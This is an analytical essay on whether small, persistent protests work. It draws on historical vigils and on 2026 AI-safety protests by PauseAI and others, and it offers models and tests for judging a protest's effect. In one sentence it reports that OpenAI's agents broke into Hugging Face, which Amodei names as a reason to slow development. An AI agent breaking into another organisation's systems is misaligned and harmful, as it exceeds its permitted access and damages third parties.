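A simple model shows what a group would need to know. Let N be its number of organisers, s the share who are still active a year later, p the number of protests it holds each year, and r the number of new organisers each protest brings in who are still there at the end of the year. Then

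organisers next year = s × N + p × r.

Suppose a group has ten organisers and holds six protests a year, every second protest brings in one new organiser, and 70 percent of existing organisers stay (all these numbers are invented). Next year it will have

0.7 × 10 + 6 × 0.5 = 10 organisers,

so it neither grows nor shrinks. With five organisers it would grow, and with 20 it would shrink, because it would lose six people a year and gain only three. In general it settles at p × r / (1 − s).

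| Protests a year | New organisers per protest | Organisers who stay | Group settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 70% | 10 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 80% | 15 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 70% | 20 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 40% | 10 |

Persuading one more organiser in ten to stay makes the group 50 percent larger. Holding twice as many protests doubles the group's size, unless the extra work drives people out. If only 40 percent stay, the group ends up no larger than before.

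To keep growing, a group needs its recruits to organise protests of their own. If each organiser adds 0.6 protests a year, as in the first example, and each protest brings in half a new organiser on average, each organiser recruits 0.3 others a year. That replaces the 30 percent who leave. At any higher rate, the group grows steadily until it runs out of people willing to join.

At the Tea Party's rate, a crowd of 24 would produce about two new local organisers, four times the rate in this example. A monthly picket of the same 24 people could hardly sustain that, because it would soon have recruited everyone present. The model should also count only people who joined because of the protest, and many who joined PauseAI after the alarming news of September 2026 would have done so anyway.

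The share of protesters who stay involved may be the hardest number to find. Fillieule and Neveu note that organisations very often keep no records that researchers could use to trace former members. A group that counts only new sign-ups can think it is growing while it loses more organisers each year than it gains.

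## Long vigils by one person or a few

A few vigils have lasted years or even decades with only one person or a handful present at a time, so they are a good test of what persistence adds when numbers stay tiny. Greenham Common and Greta Thunberg's school strike also began with very few people, but both grew huge, so persistence alone doesn't explain what they achieved.

| Vigil | Who kept it going | How long | Main demand | What became of the demand |
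|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Detrick, Maryland | Quakers and other pacifists | 1959–1961 | An end to work on germ and chemical weapons | The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 |
| White House, Washington | A few volunteers, in shifts | From 1981; tent removed in 2025 | Nuclear disarmament | Not met |
| Greenham Common, England | Women living in camps, with tens of thousands of visitors on some days | 1981–2000 | No cruise missiles at the base | The last missiles left in 1991 |
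| Parliament Square, London | Brian Haw and a few supporters | 2001–2011, continued by others until 2013 | An end to sanctions on Iraq, later to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq | Sanctions ended in 2003, after the invasion Haw opposed |
| Swedish parliament, Stockholm | Greta Thunberg, at first alone | 2018–2023, mostly on Fridays | Emission cuts in line with the Paris climate agreement | Not met |

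### Forty-four years outside the White House

On 3 June 1981 William Thomas appeared outside the White House with a placard that read "Wanted: Wisdom and Honesty", as Spencer and Thomas (2025) recount in *White House Peace Vigil, ANA Fall Meeting, and Move the Money Campaign*. Concepción Picciotto joined him that August, and his future wife, Ellen, joined in 1984. Police made hundreds of arrests before a judge allowed the vigil to stay as long as somebody was always there, according to Zangas (2026) in *Evicted Peace Vigil Activists Stake Claim To Lost First Amendment Rights*.

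Staffing a vigil for 168 hours a week takes as much time as four full-time jobs. The volunteers managed it partly because several shared a house nine blocks away that Thomas had bought with a $90,000 inheritance (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009).

The vigil's most traceable result is a local vote on nuclear disarmament. The Thomases visited every member of Congress each year for three years, about 1,500 trips by Ellen's count. *D.C. BALLOT BECOMES GROUND ZERO FOR DISARMAMENT* (Sanchez, 1993) reports that they got three replies, all saying that the members needed to hear from their constituents first. So the couple and a small group of volunteers collected enough signatures to put the question to Washington's voters. Initiative 37, which called for a constitutional amendment to abolish nuclear weapons, passed in September 1993 by 41,008 votes to 31,904 (Clardy, 1993, *Anti-nuke initiative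 OK'd by D.C. voters*).

Eleanor Holmes Norton, the city's delegate in Congress, had said she would ignore the result. She thought the constitution was the wrong place for disarmament and worried that the amendment would hurt the city's campaign for statehood. According to the campaigners' own account, the Proposition One Committee's *Text of Initiative 37*, she later met them and worked out a compromise. In January 1994 she introduced an ordinary bill, the *Nuclear Disarmament and Economic Conversion Act* (1994), which cites Initiative 37 by number.

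Norton has introduced a version of the bill in every Congress since. When she introduced it for the 17th time, in March 2025, she again traced it to the 1993 vote, in a statement quoted in Ellen Thomas's *End Nuclear Weapons*. Few protesters have evidence as good as a legislator's public account of where her bill came from. But the bill has never got out of committee. The 2025 version, the *Nuclear Weapons Abolition and Conversion Act of 2025*, started with eight cosponsors in a House of 435, and its main provisions would take effect only once every nuclear-armed country had begun to disarm.

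It is also doubtful how much the vigil itself contributed. The campaigners won the vote by going to shopping centres, bus stops and churches, where they say they gathered 25,000 signatures in six months. If each signature took five minutes (an invented figure), that is

25,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 2,080 hours,

or about 12 weeks of keeping somebody at the tent. A couple who had never sat outside the White House could have run the same petition. On the other hand, the Thomases met through vigils in the park, and without the vigil they might not have spent five years on a ballot measure. AI campaigners could copy the petition without the tent, and American voters passed nearly every measure restricting data centres in November 2026.

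The vigil also let its volunteers talk to many people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described tourists stopping every few minutes with questions, challenges and thanks. At 50 conversations a day (again an invented figure), the volunteers would have had about 800,000 in 44 years. That is far more than two dozen people could have in an afternoon, but the tourists came from all over the world, so they had no shared representative to write to.

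The American stockpile has shrunk from more than 20,000 warheads in 1981 to fewer than 4,000. The end of the Cold War and treaties with Moscow explain most of the reduction, and there seems to be no evidence linking it to the vigil. Even much larger American peace protests had no clear effect on defence spending in Giugni's data.

On 5 September 2025 a correspondent for a conservative network told President Trump that the peace vigil's tent across the street from the White House was an eyesore. Trump said he hadn't known about it and ordered his staff to take it down that day, according to Associated Press' *A decades-long peace vigil outside the White House is dismantled* (2025). If he was telling the truth, he had been president for more than four and a half years in total without learning of the vigil.

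Officers took the tent two days later and finished dismantling the site on the night of 18 September (Deseret News, 2025). The vigil could be considered over once the tent was gone, but its leader, Philipos Melaku-Bello, kept coming every day that autumn with a sign. A year later the volunteers held a remembrance for the vigil at the same spot.

### A law aimed at one man

Brian Haw set up camp opposite the British Parliament on 2 June 2001 to protest against United Nations sanctions on Iraq. He stayed for almost ten years, and after the attacks of 11 September he changed his placards to oppose the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

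The authorities spent much of that time trying to move Haw. Westminster council went to court in 2002, arguing that he was obstructing the pavement, and lost. In 2005 Parliament passed a law, largely to get rid of him, that required police authorisation for demonstrations in an area stretching up to a kilometre from the square. The High Court decided that the law didn't cover him, because his demonstration had begun before it came into force. The Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2006, and police soon removed most of his placards, leaving him a strip three metres wide. But in January 2007 a judge found that the conditions police had set were too unclear, and cleared him of breaking them.

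The law was easier to use against other people. The first person convicted under it was Maya Evans, who had stood near the Cenotaph, Britain's national war memorial, reading out the names of British soldiers killed in Iraq. Parliament repealed the requirement for authorisation in 2011, but the act that did so also banned tents and sleeping equipment in Parliament Square. Haw died of cancer that June, and the last of the camp went in 2013.

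Haw was therefore important enough for Parliament to legislate about, yet he had no visible influence on the wars. The sanctions ended in May 2003, two months after the invasion, because the government they targeted had fallen. His persistence did bring him recognition. Channel 4 viewers voted him the most inspiring political figure of 2007, and the artist Mark Wallinger won the Turner Prize that year for an exact copy of his placards. (Numbers did no better than persistence against the Iraq war. At least 750,000 people marched through London in February 2003, and Britain invaded the following month.)

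Officials acted against the tents and placards at both Haw's protest and the White House vigil, but didn't change the policies being protested. A permanent vigil at an AI lab might meet the same response sooner, since a company can have protesters removed from its own land without waiting for a new law.

### Two vigils against weapons that later went

In September 1981 a group of women marched from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base west of London where the government planned to station American nuclear cruise missiles. They had meant to go home afterwards, but several stayed. In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the base. The missiles began arriving anyway in November 1983, a few months after Margaret Thatcher, who supported their deployment, won a landslide election.

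In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the type of missile kept at Greenham, and the last ones left in 1991. People disagree about how much the camp had to do with it.

Supporters of NATO's policy credit the missiles for the treaty. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy them while offering to negotiate over the Soviet Union's own new missiles. In this view, Moscow agreed to scrap its missiles only because the West now had some to trade. If so, stopping the deployment in 1983, as the women wanted, would have prevented the treaty.

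The peace movement's defenders trace the treaty's terms to the protests. Reagan first proposed scrapping all these missiles in November 1981, shortly after hundreds of thousands of people had marched in Bonn, London and other European cities. Allied governments needed an offer that would calm their voters, and Gorbachev accepted much the same offer six years later. This account is plausible, but it gives most of the credit to the marchers rather than the Greenham camp, which was two months old and tiny when Reagan spoke.

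Diplomacy and the wider movement probably both mattered, and the camp's contribution is hard to separate from theirs. The treaty also removed Soviet missiles, from bases where nobody could have camped in protest. The camp may have kept the issue in the news once the missiles had arrived and there was less reason to march. Its clearest victory came in 1990, when two of the women persuaded Britain's highest court to strike down the byelaws that had made it a crime to enter the base.

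A policy change also followed the vigil at Fort Detrick, but the link between the two is even weaker. Larry Scott, a Quaker, began the vigil in 1959 outside the army's centre for germ warfare research, and it ended in 1961. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. By then, the programme faced other pressures that didn't depend on the vigil. Nerve gas from an army test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah, scientists were lobbying against the programme, and many officials doubted that germ weapons were of any military use.

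The vigil at Fort Detrick lasted about two years, and its traceable result was an organisation. In 1961 the group moved to Washington, where it published a newspaper and held film screenings and discussions. It became the Washington Peace Center, which supported other activists until 2020.

### Doctor Spock and the women in the rain

Activists tell a story about a member of Women Strike for Peace, a group opposed to nuclear testing, who felt foolish protesting in the rain outside Kennedy's White House. Years later she heard Benjamin Spock, the American paediatrician whose childcare manual sold tens of millions of copies, say that his turning point had been seeing a small group of women protesting there in the rain. The story appears in Rebecca Solnit's *Hope in the Dark*, in a passage quoted in Sightline Institute's *There Is Such a Thing as Too Much Rebecca Solnit* (2014).

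If the story is true, those women achieved a great deal. Spock became one of the country's most famous peace campaigners, and in 1965 he encouraged Martin Luther King to criticise American policy in Vietnam, according to the King Institute's *Spock, Benjamin*.

But the story is poorly sourced. Solnit's version is at best third-hand, since it passed from Spock to an unnamed woman and then to Solnit. It gives no date for either the protest or Spock's remark.

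Spock himself gave other explanations in two accounts, neither of which mentions women in the rain. In 1968 he told *Life* magazine that his turning point was "a matter of wording", as quoted in the New England Historical Society's *The Trial of Dr. Benjamin Spock*. Kennedy had justified new nuclear tests in 1962 by saying that the Soviet Union might catch up, and Spock concluded that a country would always find an excuse for more bombs, whether it was ahead or behind. In *Spotlight on candidate Spock* (1972), he said he had been reluctantly persuaded that without a test ban more children would die of cancer or be born with defects.

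A protest on 15 January 1962 could have inspired the story. Nearly 2,000 women and children from Women Strike for Peace picketed the White House in pouring rain that day, as Alex Boulton describes in a University of Sheffield history magazine. The date fits, because Spock joined the campaign against testing later that year. But the protest was much larger than the one in the story, so if he meant this protest, the story isn't about a tiny one. Spock also worked in Cleveland, more than 300 miles away, though he could have been visiting Washington or could have seen a photograph.

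The story could still be true. Spock's own two accounts differ, so he may have had several turning points, and he may have seen a smaller group on another wet day. But what he told reporters in the 1960s and 1970s is better evidence than somebody's memory of a remark, so the story is too weakly supported for organisers to use as proof that a small protest can convert a powerful ally.

There is better evidence that the larger campaign worked. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, Kennedy's science adviser later credited the group, along with the chemist Linus Pauling and the organisation Spock had joined, with persuading the president to support the 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests. Kennedy was fairly easy to persuade, since he had already proposed a test ban. Grinnell College recounts that fourteen students drove a thousand miles in 1961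 to fast outside the White House for three days, partly to support that proposal. A small group may find it easier to encourage a president who already leans its way than to change a president's mind.

### Greta Thunberg's first day

On 20 August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, sat alone outside the Swedish parliament with a sign announcing a school strike for the climate. Seven months later more than a million people joined strikes in over 100 countries, by the organisers' estimates. Her protest seems to have grown faster than any other started by one person.

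Persistence can't explain the start of that growth, because other people joined her on the second day. In Granovetter's model of crowds, she had a threshold of 0, meaning she would protest alone, and somebody with a threshold of 1, who would join a single protester, happened to be nearby. Several other things helped.

- Sweden had just been through a summer of extreme heat and forest fires, and a general election was three weeks away.
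- The founder of a climate start-up photographed her on the first day and posted the picture to a large online following.
- Her mother was a well-known opera singer, and the family's book about their life and the climate came out the same week.
- Any pupil could copy the strike on a Friday without money or much organisation, and environmental groups were ready to help those who did.
- A child sitting alone with a hand-painted sign made a memorable picture, and she turned out to be an exceptional speaker.

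Greta Thunberg's persistence probably mattered more later. She struck every school day until the election and then on Fridays, which gave pupils elsewhere a fixed day to join in. But global emissions kept rising after a brief fall during the pandemic, so even her strike succeeded mostly in mobilising people and drawing attention.

Climate strikes weren't new either. Pupils had held one on the first day of the Paris climate summit in November 2015, and organisers claimed 50,000 participants in more than 100 countries. Although it started much larger than Thunberg's strike, few people remember it.

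### The vigils nobody remembers

Alan Durning of Sightline Institute objected that Solnit's stories suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that lasted or succeeded. He said he could write his own book about activism that had no discernible effect even many years later, and that buying a lottery ticket isn't sensible just because some people win.

Nobody knows how often solitary protests succeed, because nobody keeps a list of the forgotten ones. Suppose that five in the past 60 years led to something important. The success rate would be 10 percent if people held 50 such protests in that time, but 0.1 percent if they held 5,000. Many must have been forgotten, since Madison's newspapers didn't cover most of the vigils in police records, even though these were recent events in the reporters' own city.

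Location also distorts the record, because a vigil at the White House or in Parliament Square, where there are many tourists and political reporters, is much more likely to be remembered than an equally persistent one outside a factory. Famous vigils can show that a handful of people sometimes get a question onto a ballot or found an organisation that outlasts them, but not how often this happens.

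Looking only at vigils that went on for decades can also understate how often vigils succeed, because it leaves out the quickest successes along with the forgotten failures. Most protesters go home once they get what they want, as Elliot Callender promised to do outside Anthropic, so a vigil that won in a week would not count as a long one.

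## How to judge whether one small protest made a difference

Protesters who get what they asked for still have to show that they helped bring it about. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the heads of four leading AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. This was close to what many protesters wanted. The London marchers had asked AI companies for something similar that February, so they could reasonably wonder whether they had helped.

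### Too many explanations

The executives had plenty of other reasons to speak up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) instead noted that the consensus came after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning. Berkowitz pointed out that the midterm elections were 51 days away, and that restraint might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms someone else would set.

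Employees also applied pressure through their July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei's essay links to the petition and borrows its title, so he clearly knew about it. Protesters seem to have no comparable evidence for that day's protest.

Everyone who explains such a decision has a reason to slant the explanation, which can distort the record even if nobody lies. If Amodei credited protesters, he would encourage more protests. Reporters prefer a dramatic event from last week to pressure that built up over three years. Organisers need supporters to believe that the last protest achieved something, or they won't come to the next one.

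Even with perfect information, credit for an outcome can be hard to divide. Suppose a company will publish a safety report if at least two of three things happen: a picket, a critical news story and a letter from lawmakers. If all three happen, removing any one of them changes nothing, so none made a difference on its own. If only the picket and the letter happen, both were necessary, and the protesters and the lawmakers can each truthfully say that the report wouldn't exist without them.

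It is more useful to ask how much the picket raised the chance of a report. If the story and the letter each have a 50 percent chance of happening, independently of each other, the chance of a report is

0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent without the picket, and

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent with it.

The picket is worth 50 percentage points in this example, even though it will sometimes turn out to have been unnecessary.

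Delayed effects make all this harder to judge. An organiser who looks for results after a week will miss the volunteer who first meets an MP two years later. But if she waits two years, so much else will have happened that she can't tell what the protest added.

### What a poll can detect

Polling people before and after a protest sounds like a way round the conflicting stories, but a picket is far too small for it. If half the public supports a pause, and a pollster asks 1,000 people before the picket and a different 1,000 afterwards, the margin of error for the change is

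1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points. It falls to 3.7 points if 76 percent hold the view, which was the share of Americans worried about extinction in 2023. So a change of less than about 4 points could easily be chance.

San Francisco has roughly 700,000 adults. A city poll with a 4.4 percent margin of error could detect the effect of the October rally outside OpenAI only if the two dozen protesters had changed about 31,000 minds, or nearly 1,300 each. Even the shifts of 2 to 5 percent reported in a summary of *Protest movements*, which mostly covers far larger movements, are partly within that margin.

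The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a change of a tenth of a point would take about 1.9 million people in each poll, more than twice the population of San Francisco. Asking the same people both times works better. If their two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the margin for 1,000 people falls to about 2 points, which is still far too wide to detect the effect of a picket.

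Even a perfect poll would record the effects of everything else in the news that week along with the picket's. Critics also can't fairly cite a poll that shows no change as proof that the picket failed, because the poll would have shown no change even if the picket had worked.

### Following the links

Historians explain single events without polls by working out who knew what and when. Political scientists use a formal version of this method, called process tracing. The researcher lists the steps by which the protest could have led to the result and, for each one, looks for evidence that would be likely if that step had happened and unlikely if it hadn't.

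Contribution analysis, which evaluators often use for government programmes, starts from a similar chain, but the evaluator only tries to show that the protest was one of several causes. This is usually the right aim for a picket, which could hardly change a company's policy alone. The evaluator still has to test the rival explanations as seriously as the favoured one.

| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
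|---|---|---|
| The target knew of the protest and its demand | A briefing note, or a remark in an interview | The target was away and nobody passed the demand on |
| Colleagues discussed it | Emails or minutes, or several people who separately recall a meeting | Staff who would have been in the room recall nothing |
| The target acted sooner or differently | A draft or timetable that changed after the protest | A decision that dates from before the protest |
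| Insiders give the protest some credit | Accounts from people with nothing to gain, such as former staff | Consistent accounts that give other reasons |

Some of this evidence can count strongly for or against a protest's influence, but not both. A protest can't have caused a decision made before it took place, as with Google's first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a decision made afterwards proves very little. An email proposing to do what the protesters asked would be nearly conclusive evidence of influence, but the lack of one means little because companies rarely write or release such emails.

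### "One down, two to go"

PauseAI claimed a win that is small and recent enough to examine step by step. In its invitation to the march of 28 February 2026, PauseAI asked the heads of AI companies to support a "pause in principle", meaning that they would back a pause if every other player paused at the same time and independent auditors verified compliance. The organisers wrote that Hassabis had agreed to this two years after PauseAI first called for it. "So one down, two to go!" they added, and said that Amodei and Altman "should only need a bit more pressure".

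The statement they had in mind came from an interview at Davos, which *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the writer Robert Wright. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he said. He added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed, at least on some minimum standards.

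This was not the first time that someone had put the idea to him.

| Date | Who raised it | Question or request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Hannah Fry, presenter of DeepMind's podcast | Does DeepMind have a responsibility to pause at any point? | "Potentially" |
| September 2025 | Michaël Trazzi, on hunger strike outside DeepMind | Say publicly that DeepMind will halt if all other major AI companies agree to | None found |
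| January 2026 | Emily Chang | Would you advocate a pause if the other companies were willing? | "I think so" |

The podcast is the strongest evidence against PauseAI's claim. In DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022), Hassabis said that as AI neared human abilities, "the best thing to do might be to pause" the push for better performance and study the systems in detail. He had already discussed this with the mathematician Terence Tao. The interview came out 14 months before Stewart and Miller put up their banner outside his office, so protests about AI can't have given him the idea.

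The protests may still have made Hassabis more willing to repeat it. He very probably knew about the protesters, who had demonstrated at his company's office several times. Lawmakers addressed their August 2025 letter to him, and Trazzi's request also named him. Trazzi says that DeepMind employees who met him in the street expressed support. But there seems to be no public evidence that Hassabis discussed the demand with anyone, or that any insider credits the protests. Hassabis told Chang that he had always dreamed of scientists collaborating on the last steps.

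A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose someone starts with a 30 percent chance that the protests influenced what Hassabis would say. If they did, put the chance of a yes to Chang at 90 percent. If they didn't, his record still makes a yes likely, at say 80 percent (all these numbers are invented). Hearing the yes then raises the 30 percent only to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 33 percent.

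Suppose someone found an email in which an adviser suggested an answer because of the protesters outside. If such an email had a 20 percent chance of surfacing when the protests mattered and a 1 percent chance otherwise, finding it would raise the original 30 percent estimate that they mattered to 90 percent, while not finding it would lower the estimate only to 26 percent.

The protest may also have had an effect through Chang, whose question closely resembled Trazzi's request. She may have got the idea from the protesters or from coverage of them, or thought of it herself, since it is an obvious question for a man who says that competition prevents him from slowing down. Asking her or her producers is the easiest test available, because they could probably clear this up in one email.

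How much the win was worth is a separate question. Wright thought the statement was easy to make, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree. Hassabis also didn't mention auditors in the exchange Wright quotes, so he did not quite meet PauseAI's own definition. The same week, while discussing component shortages, he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that slower progress "may be a good thing". Amodei also preferred a slowdown but doubted that anyone could enforce one, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. If Hassabis's "I think so" counted as a win, Amodei's position in January arguably came close to counting as one too.

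The statement may have had some influence later. Stephanie Chan, who signed the employees' petition in July, named Hassabis as one of the leaders who had supported being able to slow down. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. Hassabis spent months building support for an American-led AI watchdog, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That is a more serious effort than one answer at Davos, but it isn't a campaign for a pause.

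By September a generous count could have been "three down", though a strict one might still have been zero. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which resembles PauseAI's demand for auditors, and proposed coordination between companies and then between countries. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting", and that the idea of a pause had made little sense in 2023, when PauseAI began asking for one. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

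PauseAI can fairly say that Hassabis publicly agreed with most of its demand, but it has no good evidence that its protests were the reason. In its press release on the day of the march, PauseAI cited his support without claiming to have caused it.

### Is a picket worth a hundred hours?

Organisers have to decide whether to hold the next picket long before anyone can trace the effects of the last one. An expected-value calculation can help them decide by showing which of their guesses matters most. It multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products and subtracts the cost.

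Suppose 24 people each spend three hours on a picket and the organisers spend another 28 preparing it, for a total of 100 hours. To compare unlike results, measure each in hours of useful campaigning. Say the picket has

- a 40 percent chance of a news story worth 50 hours
- on average, half a lasting recruit who wouldn't have joined otherwise and who gives 150 hours
- a one in 10,000 chance of tipping a decision for which the group would gladly work a million hours.

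The chance of coverage is roughly what a picket of this size had in Madison's newspapers, and the other numbers are invented. The expected value is

(0.4 × 50) + (0.5 × 150) + (0.0001 × 1,000,000) − 100 = 95 hours.

So the picket looks worthwhile. The table shows what happens to that figure when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Pessimistic value | Result | Optimistic value | Result |
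|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 200 | −5 | 72 | +123 |
| Chance of coverage | 4% | +77 | 100% | +125 |
| Lasting recruits | 0 | +20 | 2 | +320 |
| Chance of tipping a decision | 1 in a million | −4 | 1 in 1,000 | +995 |

The chance of tipping a decision matters most, and it is also what organisers know least about. Their record hardly narrows it down. Suppose AI groups have held 300 small protests and none has tipped a decision. If the true success rate were 1 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of 300 failures in a row, since 0.99 to the 300th power is about 0.05. Success rates of one in 200 and one in a million are therefore both compatible with that record.

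If the group values the right decision at 100 million hours instead, the picket is worth nearly 10,000 hours, and the other entries barely affect the total. But if the picket is just as likely to tip the decision the wrong way, the expected benefit and harm cancel, leaving a net loss of 5 hours. Anyone who justifies small protests by their rare large successes therefore also needs a reason to think that equally large setbacks are less likely.

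A group can avoid part of this problem by comparing the picket with another use of the time. If 100 hours of lobbying would have the same one in 10,000 chance of tipping the decision, that chance doesn't affect the comparison, and the choice depends mostly on recruits, whom the group can count. If lobbying has twice the chance, the extra chance is worth 100 hours, which is more than the 75 hours the picket gains from recruits.

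### Tests a small group could run

The easiest way to improve the judgement is to write down, before the protest, what would count as success. Trazzi's hunger strike nearly had such a test. A critic invited him to post predictions, set a reminder to look back on 20 December 2025, and offered to change position somewhat if coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. Trazzi later replied with a 22-minute documentary about the strike. The film can't settle whether the strike worked, because he chose what to include after he knew the outcome. The critic's condition was a better test, although someone would still have had to decide what counted as viral.

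Before a protest, a group should name only one or two results it wants, a deadline, and an outsider to judge whether they happened. If it names 20, one will probably happen anyway. It could also ask outsiders beforehand how likely each result is without the protest. If PauseAI had done this for its pause in principle and included auditors in the definition, nobody would now need to argue about whether the count is three or zero.

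Chance could also choose the dates. A group that often pickets the same office loses little by letting a coin decide the week. Suppose it picks ten pairs of neighbouring weeks and tosses a coin for each pair, then counts new sign-ups from people living nearby. If an ordinary week brings ten, the ten weeks without a picket should bring about 100. Chance variation in the difference between the two totals is roughly

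1.96 × √(100 + 100) = 28 sign-ups,

so the group could detect an effect of about three extra sign-ups per picket. Alarming news would make the counts jumpier than this formula allows, though comparing neighbouring weeks removes some of that. The group would also have to stick to the coin's choice when a big story breaks in the wrong week.

Choosing protest sites at random is harder to do on a useful scale. Suppose organisers list 100 legislators' offices, picket 50 at random, and record which legislators speak publicly about AI risk within two months. If 10 percent would have spoken anyway and a picket doubles that, organisers can expect five speakers in the group without pickets and ten in the group with them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. To detect a doubling reliably, they would need about 200 offices in each group, which together would cover nearly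 every district in the House of Representatives.

A group can track sign-ups from a picket without randomizing anything. It can print a separate web address on each picket's flyers, ask newcomers what first brought them, and check who is still active after three months and after a year. The number who stay active is the most important figure for comparing a picket with lobbying. This count will miss people who saw the picket and signed up months later, and it will include some who would have joined anyway. Asking newcomers whether they had already planned to join would at least roughly correct for the second problem.

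Of these tests, only interviews could reveal what happened inside a company or a legislator's office. Someone from outside the campaign should do them, and should begin by asking what has changed the interviewee's mind about AI over the past year. An unprompted mention of the protest is much stronger evidence than a polite yes to a question about it. Former employees have less reason to protect the company, and several people who separately describe the same meeting are more convincing than one. In Britain, anyone can also use freedom of information law to request a ministry's emails about a protest outside its building, though AI companies don't have to answer such requests.

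Even honest people can misremember, so the interviewer could ask staff about two pickets, one real and one invented. If 30 percent say they remember the real picket and 25 percent say they remember the invented one, hardly anyone noticed the real one.
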